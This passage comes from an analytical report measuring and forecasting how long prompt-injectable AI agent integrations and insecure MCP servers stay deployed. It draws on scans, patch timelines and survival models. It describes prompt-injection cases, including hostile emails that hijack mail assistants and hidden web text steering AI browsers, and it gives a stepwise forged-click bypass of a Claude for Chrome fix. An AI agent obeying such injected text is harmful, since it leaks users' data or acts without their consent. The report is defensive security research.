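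2. List everything the agent can do or reveal after reading it. Include indirect routes, such as images that load automatically from the web.
3. Suppose that the outsider controls the model, and ask what harm each of those abilities could do.
4. For each harm, name a control outside the model that would prevent it. Training doesn't count, and neither does a filter that only makes success less likely.

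If any harm lacks such a control, the integration is still prompt-injectable. Enforced human approval counts as a control for the actions it covers, but it is the weakest one that counts. The operator has to repeat the check after adding a tool, because one new ability can invalidate the result.

The mail assistant fails at step 4 because nothing prevents it from sending the contract to a stranger. Blocking outgoing files would fix that, but the operator would still need to deal with the other listed harms, such as a false message to a colleague.

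This definition is so strict that an assistant can resist 9,999 out of 10,000 attacks and still fail it. But no test can establish that success rate for attacks that don't exist yet, whereas an operator can inspect a rule about outgoing files today.

How much of the work a supplier can do depends on who runs the integration.

| Measure | Vendor of a hosted assistant | Supplier of a model for someone else's agent | Can it remediate the integration? |
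|---|---|---|---|
| More resistant model | can deliver it alone | can deliver it if the operator accepts new versions | no |
| Filters | can deliver them alone | can deliver some | no |
| Enforced approval | can deliver it alone | needs the operator | yes, for the actions it covers |
| Fewer tools or narrower access | can deliver it by removing features | needs the operator | yes, if no harmful route remains |
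| Redesign along the lines of CaMeL | can deliver most of it, but customers may have to set the rules | needs the operator | yes, for the harms its rules cover |

A model supplier can improve thousands of agents overnight, with no more work for their operators than an automatic browser update. But the supplier doesn't know which of an operator's files are confidential or which messages the business needs to send. The operator has to make those decisions, and most of them mean giving up something the agent can do now.

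## How fast are insecure agent integrations being fixed so far?

No one seems to have published a survival curve for prompt-injectable integrations. Researchers have instead measured other weaknesses in the same software, mostly missing logins and coding errors in MCP servers. Operators can remove those with a setting or a patch, so they should disappear faster than prompt injection.

Securing a server doesn't protect the agent that uses it from prompt injection. If an operator sets a password on a mail assistant's file server, the next scan will find one fewer insecure server, but a hostile email can still manipulate the assistant as easily as before.

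Scans mostly miss the email attack. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live MCP servers for many kinds of weakness but left out attacks in which a hostile document makes an agent misuse a sound server. Some attacks combine a hostile document with a server weakness. Injected text can make an agent pass a malicious command to a tool, which runs it because of a coding error, and patching the tool prevents this.

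### How many MCP servers let anyone in?

The Model Context Protocol began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where the operating system controls who can start a server. The first version, dated 5 November 2024, therefore didn't require servers on the internet to authenticate anyone. The 26 March 2025 revision made OAuth the required method for authorization over HTTP. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The June 2025 revision added a check that an access token was meant for the server receiving it, and the November 2025 revision changed how clients should identify themselves.

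Zhou and colleagues tested running servers by sending MCP's opening message to 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA. Of the 7,973 that answered correctly, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed token or key. The researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

The researchers could fully test 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw in how it handled logins. The tested group probably lacks many of the best-protected servers, because the researchers had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls.

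Padilla points out that the standard treats OAuth as optional, so the 40% figure doesn't necessarily mean that operators were ignoring the standard. The two descriptions of the standard are consistent if a server must use OAuth when it authenticates users but doesn't have to authenticate anyone. In that case, the March 2025 revision gave operators a safer method without shutting out those who didn't adopt it, much as OPC UA did for industrial equipment.

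The 40.55% is also a measurement at a single point in time. Many of these servers presumably went online after March 2025, so we can't tell from it how quickly operators of older servers added a login. But open servers were still common after the standard had a way to require one.

Padilla, an independent researcher, tested a smaller sample more thoroughly. Padilla ran four scans in July 2026, drawing on eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 live servers. Padilla then tested 414 of them, for example by sending their tools harmless versions of known attacks. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

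This number is easy to misread, and the paper at one point calls these servers "unauthenticated". A server without OAuth may still require a secret key, in which case it isn't open to everyone.

| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.6% of 7,973 servers | 91.8% of 414 servers |
| No credential of any kind needed to use tools | 40.6% of 7,973 servers | 22.8% of 464 servers |

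Padilla's servers look worse than Zhou and colleagues' in the first row and better in the second. Selection probably explains much of the first difference, because Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed MCP's opening exchange with an unauthenticated client, which excluded servers that demanded OAuth at that point. The second difference is harder to explain, though the two studies found their servers in different places and Padilla's figure comes from a single scan. Zhou and colleagues' figures are the better estimates in both rows because their sample is larger and their test is less selective.

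Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server's machine without a login. One server can offer several such tools, so the number of affected servers may be much lower. Neither study could reach servers that run on people's own computers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority.

### When 193 servers disappear in three days

Padilla's repeated scans are the closest thing to a survival curve for MCP servers. The scan of 21 July found 464 servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer answered, which left 271. At a constant rate, the half-life would be

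h = 3 × ln 2 / ln(464/271) ≈ 3.9 days

If operators had repaired those 193 servers, they would have been far quicker than web server operators were after Heartbleed. At that pace, only two of the 464 would remain after a month.

A program that disappears has not necessarily been repaired. Padilla lists more ordinary explanations: a developer's test copy expired, a free hosting service restarted, or somebody closed a laptop. The same program can also come back at a new address with the same flaw.

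Some of the 193 servers missing from the last scan may still be online. The number of confirmed servers was 140 on 18 July, 464 on 21 July and 296 on 24 July. The first jump is implausible as real growth, since it would mean that the number of MCP servers had more than tripled in three days. The last scan found only 25 servers that the previous one had missed, even though the list of addresses to try had grown from 3,948 to 4,110. Many servers probably failed to answer on 24 July.

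Padilla rated 41 servers critical, mainly because strangers could run commands on them. Only nine of those servers disappeared. Padilla concludes that the most dangerous servers are also the most persistent.

| Servers on 21 July | Number | Gone by 24 July | Share gone | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated critical | 41 | 9 | 22.0% | 8.4 days |
| All others | 423 | 184 | 43.5% | 3.6 days |

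If the critical servers had disappeared at the same rate as the others, about 18 would have disappeared. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly 1% of the time, so the data support the claim for those three days. But this calculation assumes that servers disappear independently, and one outage at a hosting company can remove many at once.

Padilla's explanation, that people depend on these servers for something close to real work, is plausible but untested. Another possibility is that Padilla's scanner rated servers partly by their lists of tools, so only servers that were working properly could get a critical rating, and those servers may be more reliable in general. Padilla also notes that critical servers made up a similar share of every scan, but this is weak support, because the share could stay steady even if the servers changed between scans.

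These disappearances aren't evidence of repair. If operators had been shutting servers down because they were dangerous, the dangerous ones should have disappeared faster than the rest, but they disappeared half as fast. The paper describes the nine servers in one place as "remediated or decommissioned", but elsewhere it correctly says that disappearance can't confirm a fix.

The scans suggest that a single half-life describes MCP servers poorly. Many are experiments that last days, and some are steady services. An integration in real use is much more likely to depend on a steady service.

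### Servers that change after installation

A repaired server can also become unsafe again. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole public MCP registry, a directory from which people install servers by name. In August 2026 it listed 21,643 servers in 72,606 versions.

Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that their description or destination changed but their identifiers did not. This is less alarming than it sounds, because any rewritten description counts, even a corrected typo, and most of the changes were to descriptions.

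The more worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept the same name while their web address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a program that has already installed one of these servers gets no warning and couldn't distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so even a careful check before installation may be out of date the same day. The registry also doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so a maintainer could repair a dangerous tool or add one without any change appearing there. This makes the registry a poor source for measuring repair, which Kraishan doesn't try to do.

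Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for 31 suspicious patterns and flagged 11.1% of the servers for something serious. A manual check of 294 findings of all kinds showed that only 56% were genuine. Correcting for false alarms in each category lowered the share of servers with serious findings to about 7.6%. Most of these servers had settings that would leave them open to anyone on the network.

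That is far below the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found, but every server they studied was already running on the internet, while many registry entries are programs that people install on their own machines.

Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan favors the explanation that careless maintenance causes both. Old technology is another warning sign. The standard has deprecated SSE, an earlier way of connecting to remote servers, but 308 of the scanned servers still declared it, and 44% of those had a serious finding. A project's popularity, measured by GitHub stars, was almost unrelated to how many problems the search found.

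### How long do maintainers take?

The best direct measurement of repair times is in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 53 flaws in 45 open-source MCP servers, collected from the US government's vulnerability database and GitHub, and measures the time from each flaw's first public report to the code change meant to fix it. About half of the flaws were command injections, which let an attacker run commands of their choice on the server.

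Maintainers repaired 41 of the 53, in 37.3 days on average. The other 12 were still unrepaired when the data ended, after an average of 92.3 days in public, so that figure is a minimum for how long they stay unrepaired.

The two averages can be combined. At a constant repair rate, the best estimate of that rate is the number of repairs divided by all the days on which a flaw was open:

λ = 41 / (41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) ≈ 0.0155 a day

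At a constant repair rate of 0.0155 per day, the half-life is 0.693/0.0155, or about 45 days. Using only the completed repairs would give 26 days. The constant rate is a simplification, and the real curve probably falls faster at first and then flattens, as most of the older curves did.

Four of the 41 repairs didn't work, which left 37 of the 53 flaws (70%) with a working fix. Those four may have failed because the work was harder than it looked, since the average repair changed 204 lines of code in three files. Shi and colleagues describe a server called Markdownify, which fetches web pages and converts them to plain text. An attacker could make it fetch pages from the private network it was on. The maintainer added a check that refused private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that the check was easy to get around.

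These times cover only the maintainer's part of the delay, and none of these studies measured how long operators then took to install the new version. The sample also favours well-known projects, whose maintainers probably respond better than most. Padilla reported 68 flaws to maintainers, mostly individual developers, and had only preliminary impressions of how they responded. Some patched within 24 hours, others were silent for weeks, and some had abandoned projects that were still running publicly.

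*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure, a median of 25 days to fix flaws in the packages that 52 open-source language model projects relied on. That median covers only the 28% of the 890 flaws studied that maintainers fixed after disclosure. They had fixed 68.9% before disclosure and never fixed 3.1%, so the median wait for a fix after disclosure was zero across all 890 flaws.

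The projects that used these packages did less well. Only nine of the 52 had any recorded security updates, though half of those updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release. Of the 33 projects that listed the versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one with a known flaw. Most of this code trains or runs models, and much of it predates agents, so it is only a rough guide to how agent developers behave.

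### Seven flaws in agent products

Dates are better documented for finished products than for MCP servers, because security firms like to publish timelines. Several recent cases concern Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser. BeyondMachines describes ShadowPrompt, a flaw that let a website give the extension instructions as if the user had typed them. The Hacker News (2026) covers two later flaws in the extension: ClaudeBleed, which let another extension control Claude, and a forged click that still worked after the ClaudeBleed fix.

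Other browsers have had similar problems. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* describes how hidden text in a Reddit thread could make Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, open the user's Gmail. In *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, Trent (2026) describes BragJack, in which one malicious extension could take over the assistants in five browser products.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Who had to act | Did it recur? |
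|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025 | Microsoft | yes, as ReLeak in 2026 |
| Hidden text in web pages (Comet) | 2025 | first fix failed | Perplexity | yes, the same hole survived the fix |
| ShadowPrompt (Claude for Chrome) | 26 December 2025 | early 2026, in version 1.0.41 | Anthropic, then each user's browser had to update | yes, as ClaudeBleed |
| ClaudeBleed (Claude for Chrome) | late April 2026 | partly, in May 2026 | Anthropic, then each user's browser | yes, as the forged click |
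| Forged click (Claude for Chrome) | 21 May 2026 | not by 14 July 2026 | Anthropic, then each user's browser | was itself a repeat |
| ReLeak (Copilot, three flaws) | July and August 2026 | September to November 2026 | Microsoft | was itself a repeat |
| BragJack (Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon, Claude) | public in September 2026 | patched in Chrome and Edge by 20 September | each vendor, then each user's browser | no repeat known so far |

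Three products had a related flaw after their vendor's first attempt at a fix, so a closed report is weak evidence that the problem has gone. The table isn't a reliable measure of how often this happens, because researchers go back to products where they have already found something, and repeated failures make better news stories.

The forged click shows how this can happen. After ClaudeBleed, Anthropic stopped other extensions from sending Claude any text they liked and restricted them to nine fixed tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The new attack worked within that limit:

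1. The user has installed Claude for Chrome and another extension that can run code on Claude's website.
2. The other extension adds a button to the page, labelled with the name of one of the nine tasks.
3. It clicks the button by program.
4. Claude's extension doesn't check whether a person made the click, and it loads the task.
5. By default the user still has to approve the task. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", Claude starts reading the mail at once.

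As Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains, the earlier fix limited what anyone could ask Claude to do but didn't restrict who could ask.

The flaw isn't in the language model. Manifold Security, which found it, says one added line of code would reject forged clicks, so technical difficulty can't explain the delay in fixing it. Anthropic released eight versions without that line, as TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports, and the flaw was still there 54 days after Manifold reported it.

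Anthropic had closed the report because it was already tracking the wider problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News reported that Anthropic then marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News also unpacked the extension and found both of the weaknesses Manifold had reported still in the code. Anthropic may have decided that the remaining risk was small, since an attacker needs a malicious extension already on the user's computer and the default setting asks for approval. That judgement would be defensible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made it or neglected the problem.

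Vendors are fixing individual flaws within weeks or months, but researchers are finding new ones at least as fast. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that in June 2026 the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, into ignoring their safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that each broke agents in a different way within about ten days in July. That month Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, also described how instructions hidden in Microsoft's platform for software teams could make a coding agent fetch sensitive data with the developer's own permissions.

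### When users have to install the fix themselves

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can write emails and manage reminders, and people run it on their own computers or on rented servers. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot until early 2026. It is the best available comparison with hosted products like Copilot, because its maintainers can publish a fix but can't install it for anyone.

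In January 2026, researchers found that a malicious link could steal the secret token for a user's OpenClaw agent, giving the attacker full control of it. The maintainers released a patch on 29 January, less than 24 hours after receiving the report, according to Admin By Request. In February, they also fixed a related flaw in less than a day.

Users updated much more slowly. On 9 February the security company SecurityScorecard reported 28,663 internet addresses with exposed OpenClaw control panels (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to HEAL Security, 78% of the exposed copies were still running older versions. If 22% had updated in 11 days at a constant rate, the half-life would be about 31 days.

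Even that is probably too generous, because people who first installed OpenClaw in February got the patched version without updating anything. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January by searching for the software's two old names. If the 78% applies to SecurityScorecard's addresses, about 22,400 copies still had an old name nine days later. The two companies scan differently, so the small difference isn't evidence of a rise, but there is no sign of a fall. Most of the apparent progress could have come from new users.

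The name on the login page only roughly indicates the version. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* also checked this name on 17,470 copies in early February and found old names on 91% of them. It treated the three names as rival products.

The number of exposed OpenClaw copies seemed to have fallen by late March. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) compares SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 with the 63,070 that Censys found on 31 March. A fall of 53% in six weeks implies a half-life of about 38 days, though the two counts again come from different scanners.

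CyberDesserts also explains why much of this drop may not reflect repairs. An operator can hide OpenClaw from scans by closing one port, but the agent keeps all its permissions. Closing the port without updating may not stop even the January attack. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that the attack also worked on copies that accepted connections only from their own computer, because the victim's browser made the connection from that computer. Closing the port also does nothing against a hostile email, which reaches the agent through the mailbox.

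Other counts differ too much to show a trend. *ASTELD* (2026) cites about 500,000 OpenClaw copies on the internet, of which more than 15,000 were open to known attacks that give full control. Feedbagel's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives 605,904 in its headline. Some scanners identify OpenClaw by its technical behaviour and others only by its name, and CyberDesserts notes that their results on the same day can differ by a factor of 1,000.

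Updating OpenClaw once would not have been enough. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. A batch of 150 arrived in February while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first 73. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) puts the total at 602 by 15 May, an average of nearly six a day since the end of January. Someone who updated once a week would have fallen about 40 advisories behind between updates. Few of these can have mattered much to any one user, but few users would have time to read 40 advisories a week to find out which ones did.

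| | Copilot (EchoLeak) | OpenClaw (January 2026 flaw) |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's time to fix | about 4 months | less than a day |
| Time for users to get the fix | none | most exposed copies still lacked it after 11 days |
| Can the vendor act for everyone? | yes | no |

Hosting companies could close some of this gap. About half of the copies of OpenClaw that Censys found in March were hosted by three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A few hosting companies acted for many users at once after Heartbleed, and these three could in principle do the same by blocking old versions. But this would interfere with machines that their customers rent and control, and it would do nothing about prompt injection.

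### Are attackers using these flaws?

Many operators of older systems acted only after an attack, as with the Slapper worm, so how quickly agents are fixed may depend on whether a similar attack hits them.

Public evidence of real attacks is patchy so far. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers. The University of Toronto reported no confirmed widespread exploitation of OpenClaw's January flaw, although Techzine reported that attack code for three OpenClaw flaws was already public. On 17 February the security company Tenable updated its entry for the flaws fixed in January, *OpenClaw / Clawdbot / Moltbot < 2026.1.29* (2026), to record that malware had exploited them. The entry's change log doesn't show how often or by whom.

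SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed OpenClaw copies it found to earlier breaches, but that count would also include machines breached for reasons unrelated to OpenClaw. On 31 March, GreyNoise saw 9,993 IP addresses probing the port that OpenClaw uses and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use that port too, so CyberDesserts doesn't treat the probes as attempts to find OpenClaw.

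In the clearest case, a hacker exploited a flaw in Cline, an open-source coding agent, to install OpenClaw on other people's computers, according to a summary on Feedbagel. The same page mentions hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace. These are real attacks on people who use agents, but a malicious add-on doesn't need prompt injection because the user installs it, as with any other malware.

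MCP servers themselves could carry injected text through tool poisoning, in which a server's description of its tools contains hidden instructions for the model. Kraishan searched 14,353 servers for tool poisoning and found none, which puts the true share of obvious cases below 0.03%. Padilla, however, reported tool poisoning findings on 47 of 414 servers, or 11%.

Differences between the tests probably explain the gap. Padilla's category also includes servers that change their tool definitions partway through a session, and its counts for each category are estimates, according to the paper, because nobody has measured how often the tests raise false alarms. Kraishan's search can't detect disguised instructions. The overt poisoning that researchers have demonstrated does seem rare in the public registry.

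Attackers may be ignoring agents because ordinary phishing still works well enough, or they may be succeeding without anyone noticing. TechRadar reports the researchers' warning that misuse of Claude for Chrome could be hard to detect, because the browser's activity and network connections can look normal. Slapper made infected servers attack other machines, which administrators could see. But a mail assistant that sends a contract to a stranger uses the same file search and mail account as usual, so its owner may never learn that something needed fixing.

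## How long will prompt-injectable integrations stay deployed?

About half of the integrations that are prompt-injectable on 5 December 2026 will probably still be running and prompt-injectable in September 2028. The halfway date could easily be a year earlier or two years later, because nobody has yet tracked a group of agent integrations over time. The estimate is based on how operators treated older systems, the first measurements of agent software, and guesses about how fast people will abandon or restrict their agents.

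### Which older system is the best guide?

| | Does a fix exist? | Who can install it? | Does it break anything? | Is there an owner? | How long does the system live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web servers (Heartbleed) | yes, a patch | the operator or a hosting company | rarely | usually | years |
| Industrial controllers | a patch for about 70% of known flaws; insecure protocols need isolation | the operator, often through a contractor | often means stopping equipment | yes, but often nobody handles updates | 20 to 30 years |
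| Old protocols (SSL, SHA-1) | yes, a newer version | both ends of the connection | cuts off old devices | usually | decades |
| Agent integrations | no patch, only restrictions or a redesign | the vendor if hosted, otherwise the operator | usually removes abilities | varies | days to years |

Web servers are the most hopeful comparison but probably the least apt. The Heartbleed patch left them working as before, while restrictions on a mail assistant limit what it can do.

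Industrial controllers are a closer comparison, because many of them accept commands from anyone who can reach them and their owners have reasons to leave them that way. But a controller can run for 20 years without anyone touching it, and most agents can't, because they depend on a language model that runs on a supplier's computers. When the supplier shuts that model down, every request to it fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. It also studies code changes in which developers moved a program off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. In 94% of them, the model's name was in the source code, so somebody had to edit the program before it would work again. The true share may be lower, because programs that read the name from an outside setting might leave no code change to find. A forgotten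 agent is therefore unlikely to last as long as a forgotten controller, unless it runs a model on its owner's hardware or the supplier redirects its requests to a newer model.

Old protocols have the kind of weakness most similar to prompt injection. But users of TLS 1.0 could switch to TLS 1.2, which did the same job, and prompt-injectable agents have no such replacement.

A protocol change in agent software shows how fast operators move when nothing forces them to. On 28 July 2026, a revision of MCP changed how a client opens a conversation with a server. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, sent both the old and the new opening message to the same 1,000 listed servers on 24 October and 24 November. Of the 422 servers that answered only the old message in October and could be compared a month later, 27 (6.4%) had begun to answer the new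 one too. This implies a half-life of about 10 months for servers that support only the old version.

However, 16 of the 27 were under one internet domain. Without that domain, the share was 2.7% and the half-life was about 25 months. In October, 17 of the 27 had refused the new message because it came without a login, so some may have switched earlier. The revision wasn't an urgent security fix, so these figures describe ordinary upkeep rather than a response to danger. Still, they are the most direct evidence of how long a design change takes to spread among MCP servers.

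### Hosted, maintained and unattended integrations

The speed of a fix depends mainly on who looks after the integration, so it helps to split the total into three classes.

- **Vendor-hosted:** the vendor runs the software and can change it for every customer at once.
- **Maintained by an organisation:** the operator has staff who update the integration, along with everything else they look after.
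- **Unattended:** the integration still runs, but nobody looks after it. An example is an agent that sorts a shared mailbox, set up by an employee who has since left.

Hosted products can change quickly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company's automated attacker planted an email that made its browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. This made the agent harder to hijack but did not eliminate the vulnerability, because the protection still depended mostly on the model.

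Wang and colleagues cite research that found a similar split with QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic. Large operators changed their systems almost all at once, while people who ran their own servers took years.

If each class has its own constant repair rate, the share still vulnerable after time t is

S(t) = sum of wᵢ × 2^(−t/hᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of integrations in class i at the start and hᵢ is the half-life of that class.

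### An illustration with 1,000 integrations

Suppose that 1,000 integrations are prompt-injectable on the day a usable fix appears. The numbers here are an illustration and not a forecast.

- 400 are hosted, with a half-life of 14 days. This is an assumption.
- 400 are maintained, with the half-life of 159 days that Empirical Security measured.
- 200 are unattended, and someone fixes 20% of them in four years. That is roughly the record of the industrial devices that Dodson and colleagues tracked, fewer than a quarter of which ever got an update.

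The half-life of the unattended class is 4 × ln 2 / −ln 0.8, or about 12.4 years (4,538 days). With t in days, the formula becomes

S(t) = 0.4 × 2^(−t/14) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/159) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/4,538)

| Time since the fix | Hosted | Maintained | Unattended | Total still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 91 | 351 | 199 | 641 |
| 73 days | 11 | 291 | 198 | 500 |
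| 1 year | 0 | 81 | 189 | 271 |
| 3 years | 0 | 3 | 169 | 173 |

(The totals can differ by one from the sum of the columns because of rounding.)

Half the integrations are safe after about 73 days, but about 27% are still vulnerable after one year and 17% after three. A constant rate with the same 73-day half-life would leave 3% vulnerable after one year. By the third year, almost all the integrations still vulnerable are unattended.

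The result depends heavily on the mix, and on whether people also retire integrations that nobody has fixed.

| Version | Half fixed or gone | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hosted, 400 maintained, 200 unattended | 73 days | 27% | 17% |
| 700 hosted, 200 maintained, 100 unattended | 23 days | 14% | 9% |
| 200 hosted, 400 maintained, 400 unattended | 282 days | 46% | 34% |
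| Original mix, and owners retire 20% of every class each year | 63 days | 22% | 9% |
| Original mix, and 160 of the unattended agents stop when their model shuts down | 64 days | 17% | 4% |

The real mix is unknown. The hosted share could be well above 40%, because every customer of a hosted assistant counts separately. Doubling the hosted class's half-life from 14 days to 28 would leave the one-year total the same to the nearest integration.

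The last row assumes that suppliers shut down the models behind those 160 agents at an even pace over 18 months, and that nobody repairs the agents. This cuts the three-year figure from 17% to 4%, a bigger effect than any plausible improvement in patching. Nobody knows how realistic these assumptions are, because Kim could only study projects that somebody had repaired. Agents that have stopped working can also be hard to spot. In about 8% of the genuine repairs that Kim's coders checked, the program had not shown its users the error, as with one that identified every dog as a golden retriever.

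### Why the total may not fall

The illustration follows one cohort, but people keep setting up new integrations. If they add a new ones each month, and each stays insecure for L months on average before someone fixes or retires it, the stock settles at

N = a × L

If 1,000 new insecure integrations appear each month and last eight months on average, the total levels off at 8,000, because as many leave each month as arrive. At a constant exit rate, half of each month's arrivals are gone in about five and a half months. That would be a respectable speed for any of the older systems, but the total doesn't fall. If operators cut the average life to four months, the total would drop to 4,000, but it would return to 8,000 if the number of new integrations each month then doubled.

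Both inputs are invented, but the panel of MCP servers gives a rough check on the mean life. Of the 960 servers that Wang and colleagues could reach in October, 85 were unreachable in November, and 47 of those were on a single host whose connections all failed. At a constant rate, the mean life is about 11 months with that host and 24 months without it. A thousand arrivals a month would then sustain a stock of 11,000 to 24,000. (A server can of course become unreachable without anyone having retired it, and an MCP server isn't a whole integration.)

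New servers have been arriving fast. Of the 1,000 servers, 991 had a publication history in the registry, and 581 of those (59%) first appeared there after late August, less than two months before the October test. The registry's size is consistent with this. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers in August, and Wang and colleagues found 49,562 records on 24 October. If the same share of the October records were new, about 20,500 were older, which is close to Kraishan's count. Some of the newly listed servers were probably running before their owners listed them.

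Arrivals can also slow down, so it is a poor assumption that inflow will stay steady. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the public registry of "skills" for OpenClaw, written instructions that teach the agent new tasks. The number of skills nearly doubled in 91 days, and most of those visible in June dated from just two months. By the end of the study, developers were adding fewer each month than at the spring peak.

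After a wave like this passes, the falling stock can look like the result of faster repair. Suppose the inflow in the example doubles to 2,000 a month for three months and then drops to 500. The stock rises from 8,000 to about 10,500, then falls by a third to about 7,100 over the next six months, even though operators make repairs no faster than before.

Better defaults would reduce the number of new insecure servers without anyone having to find the operators of existing ones. According to Padilla, the easiest way to create an internet-facing MCP server leaves it without authentication. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis once had the same problem, which took a lot of work to clean up. Padilla wants the standard tools to require authentication unless the developer turns it off. This would protect new servers from strangers, but it wouldn't stop prompt injection, for which nobody has an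 equally simple default.

### Forecasts under three conditions

**No general fix.** An integration can leave the cohort of 5 December 2026 in two ways. Its owner can retire it, or someone can restrict or redesign it until injected text can no longer do harm. If a share r of the remaining integrations leaves by retirement each year, and a share c of the rest by restriction or redesign, the share left after t years is

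S(t) = ((1 − r)(1 − c))^t

| Assumption | Retired per year (r) | Restricted or redesigned per year (c) | Half gone after | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 5% | 53 months | 86% | 63% |
| Central | 25% | 10% | 21 months | 68% | 31% |
| Fast | 40% | 25% | 10 months | 45% | 9% |

The 40% is roughly the share of servers the MCP panel would lose in a year if the October-to-November losses continued, excluding the failed host. The 25% for restriction or redesign is deliberately generous. TLS 1.0's share of traffic fell by about 45% a year between 2012 and 2018, but most of its users already had something better, and agents have no comparable replacement. The other rates are guesses.

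The three-year figures are also based on a constant rate, but older systems reached a plateau, so the figures may be too low. Model shutdowns have the opposite effect, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

**A fix that operators must adopt.** Suppose a supplier releases a design that makes agents safe and lets them do most of their current work, but each operator has to install it. The worked example is optimistic for this case because it treats the fix as an ordinary patch, and a redesign would probably take longer to adopt. If the half-life is 90 days for hosted integrations (a guess) and 25 months for maintained ones (the slower MCP figure), half of the original mix remains after one year and 32% after three.

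Operators may also install the new design and keep the old one. All 27 servers that added the new MCP version still accepted the old opening message. Wang and colleagues cite a similar case from the programming language Python, where 49 of 51 applications in one study still worked with version 2 about eight years after version 3 came out.

Model suppliers could force a fix by refusing requests from agents that lack the safer design, as browsers refused SHA-1 certificates. Their shutdowns of old models show how developers would respond. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the moves away from retired models only after the shutdown date, and that the median move came 39 days late. Such delays hurt anyone who relies on the programs but hardly matter for security, because a program that can't reach its model can't leak anything through it.

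Longer notice of a shutdown means fewer programs break, but it also leaves insecure agents running for longer. Developers were late in 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of the moves away from an OpenAI service with a year's notice. The shutdown date also has to be firm. When Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, developers kept switching at about the same weekly rate, with no rush around either date.

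Only 8% of the moves were to a different supplier, but a supplier that imposed a security fix alone could lose a larger share of its customers. When a supplier retires a model, its customers have to change something anyway, and they would have a much stronger reason to leave if it refused insecure agents while its rivals accepted them. The browser makers solved this problem by acting together.

| Condition | Clock starts | Half gone after | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years |
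|---|---|---|---|---|
| No general fix | 5 December 2026 | 21 months (10–53) | 68% (45–86%) | 31% (9–63%) |
| Fix that operators must adopt | the day of its release | 8 months (2–18) | 40% (20–60%) | 17% (5–35%) |
| Fix that platforms impose | the day they announce a cut-off date | 6 months (2–12) | 15% (5–50%) | 5% (1–15%) |

These ranges are judgements, each with about an 80% chance of containing the true figure. If a fix is imposed, the few percent still deployed would mostly be agents that run open models on their owners' machines, where no supplier can refuse them service.

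No general fix is by far the likeliest condition in the near term. The chance that nobody releases a usable one by December 2027 is about 90%, and by December 2029 about 70%. The chance that the main suppliers jointly impose one by the end of 2029 is perhaps 10%. (Browser makers took about a decade to reach that point with SHA-1 and TLS 1.0, though AI companies tend to move faster.)

These chances barely change the central date of September 2028, but they move the late end of the range earlier. Overall, there is about an 80% chance that the date by which half the cohort is gone will fall between October 2027 and December 2030.

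The decline will probably come in jumps. If one vendor hosts 30% of the cohort and decides to hold every outgoing message until the user approves it, the total could drop by almost 30 percentage points in a day. It could also stay level for a year while every vendor waits for a better defense.

### What others expect

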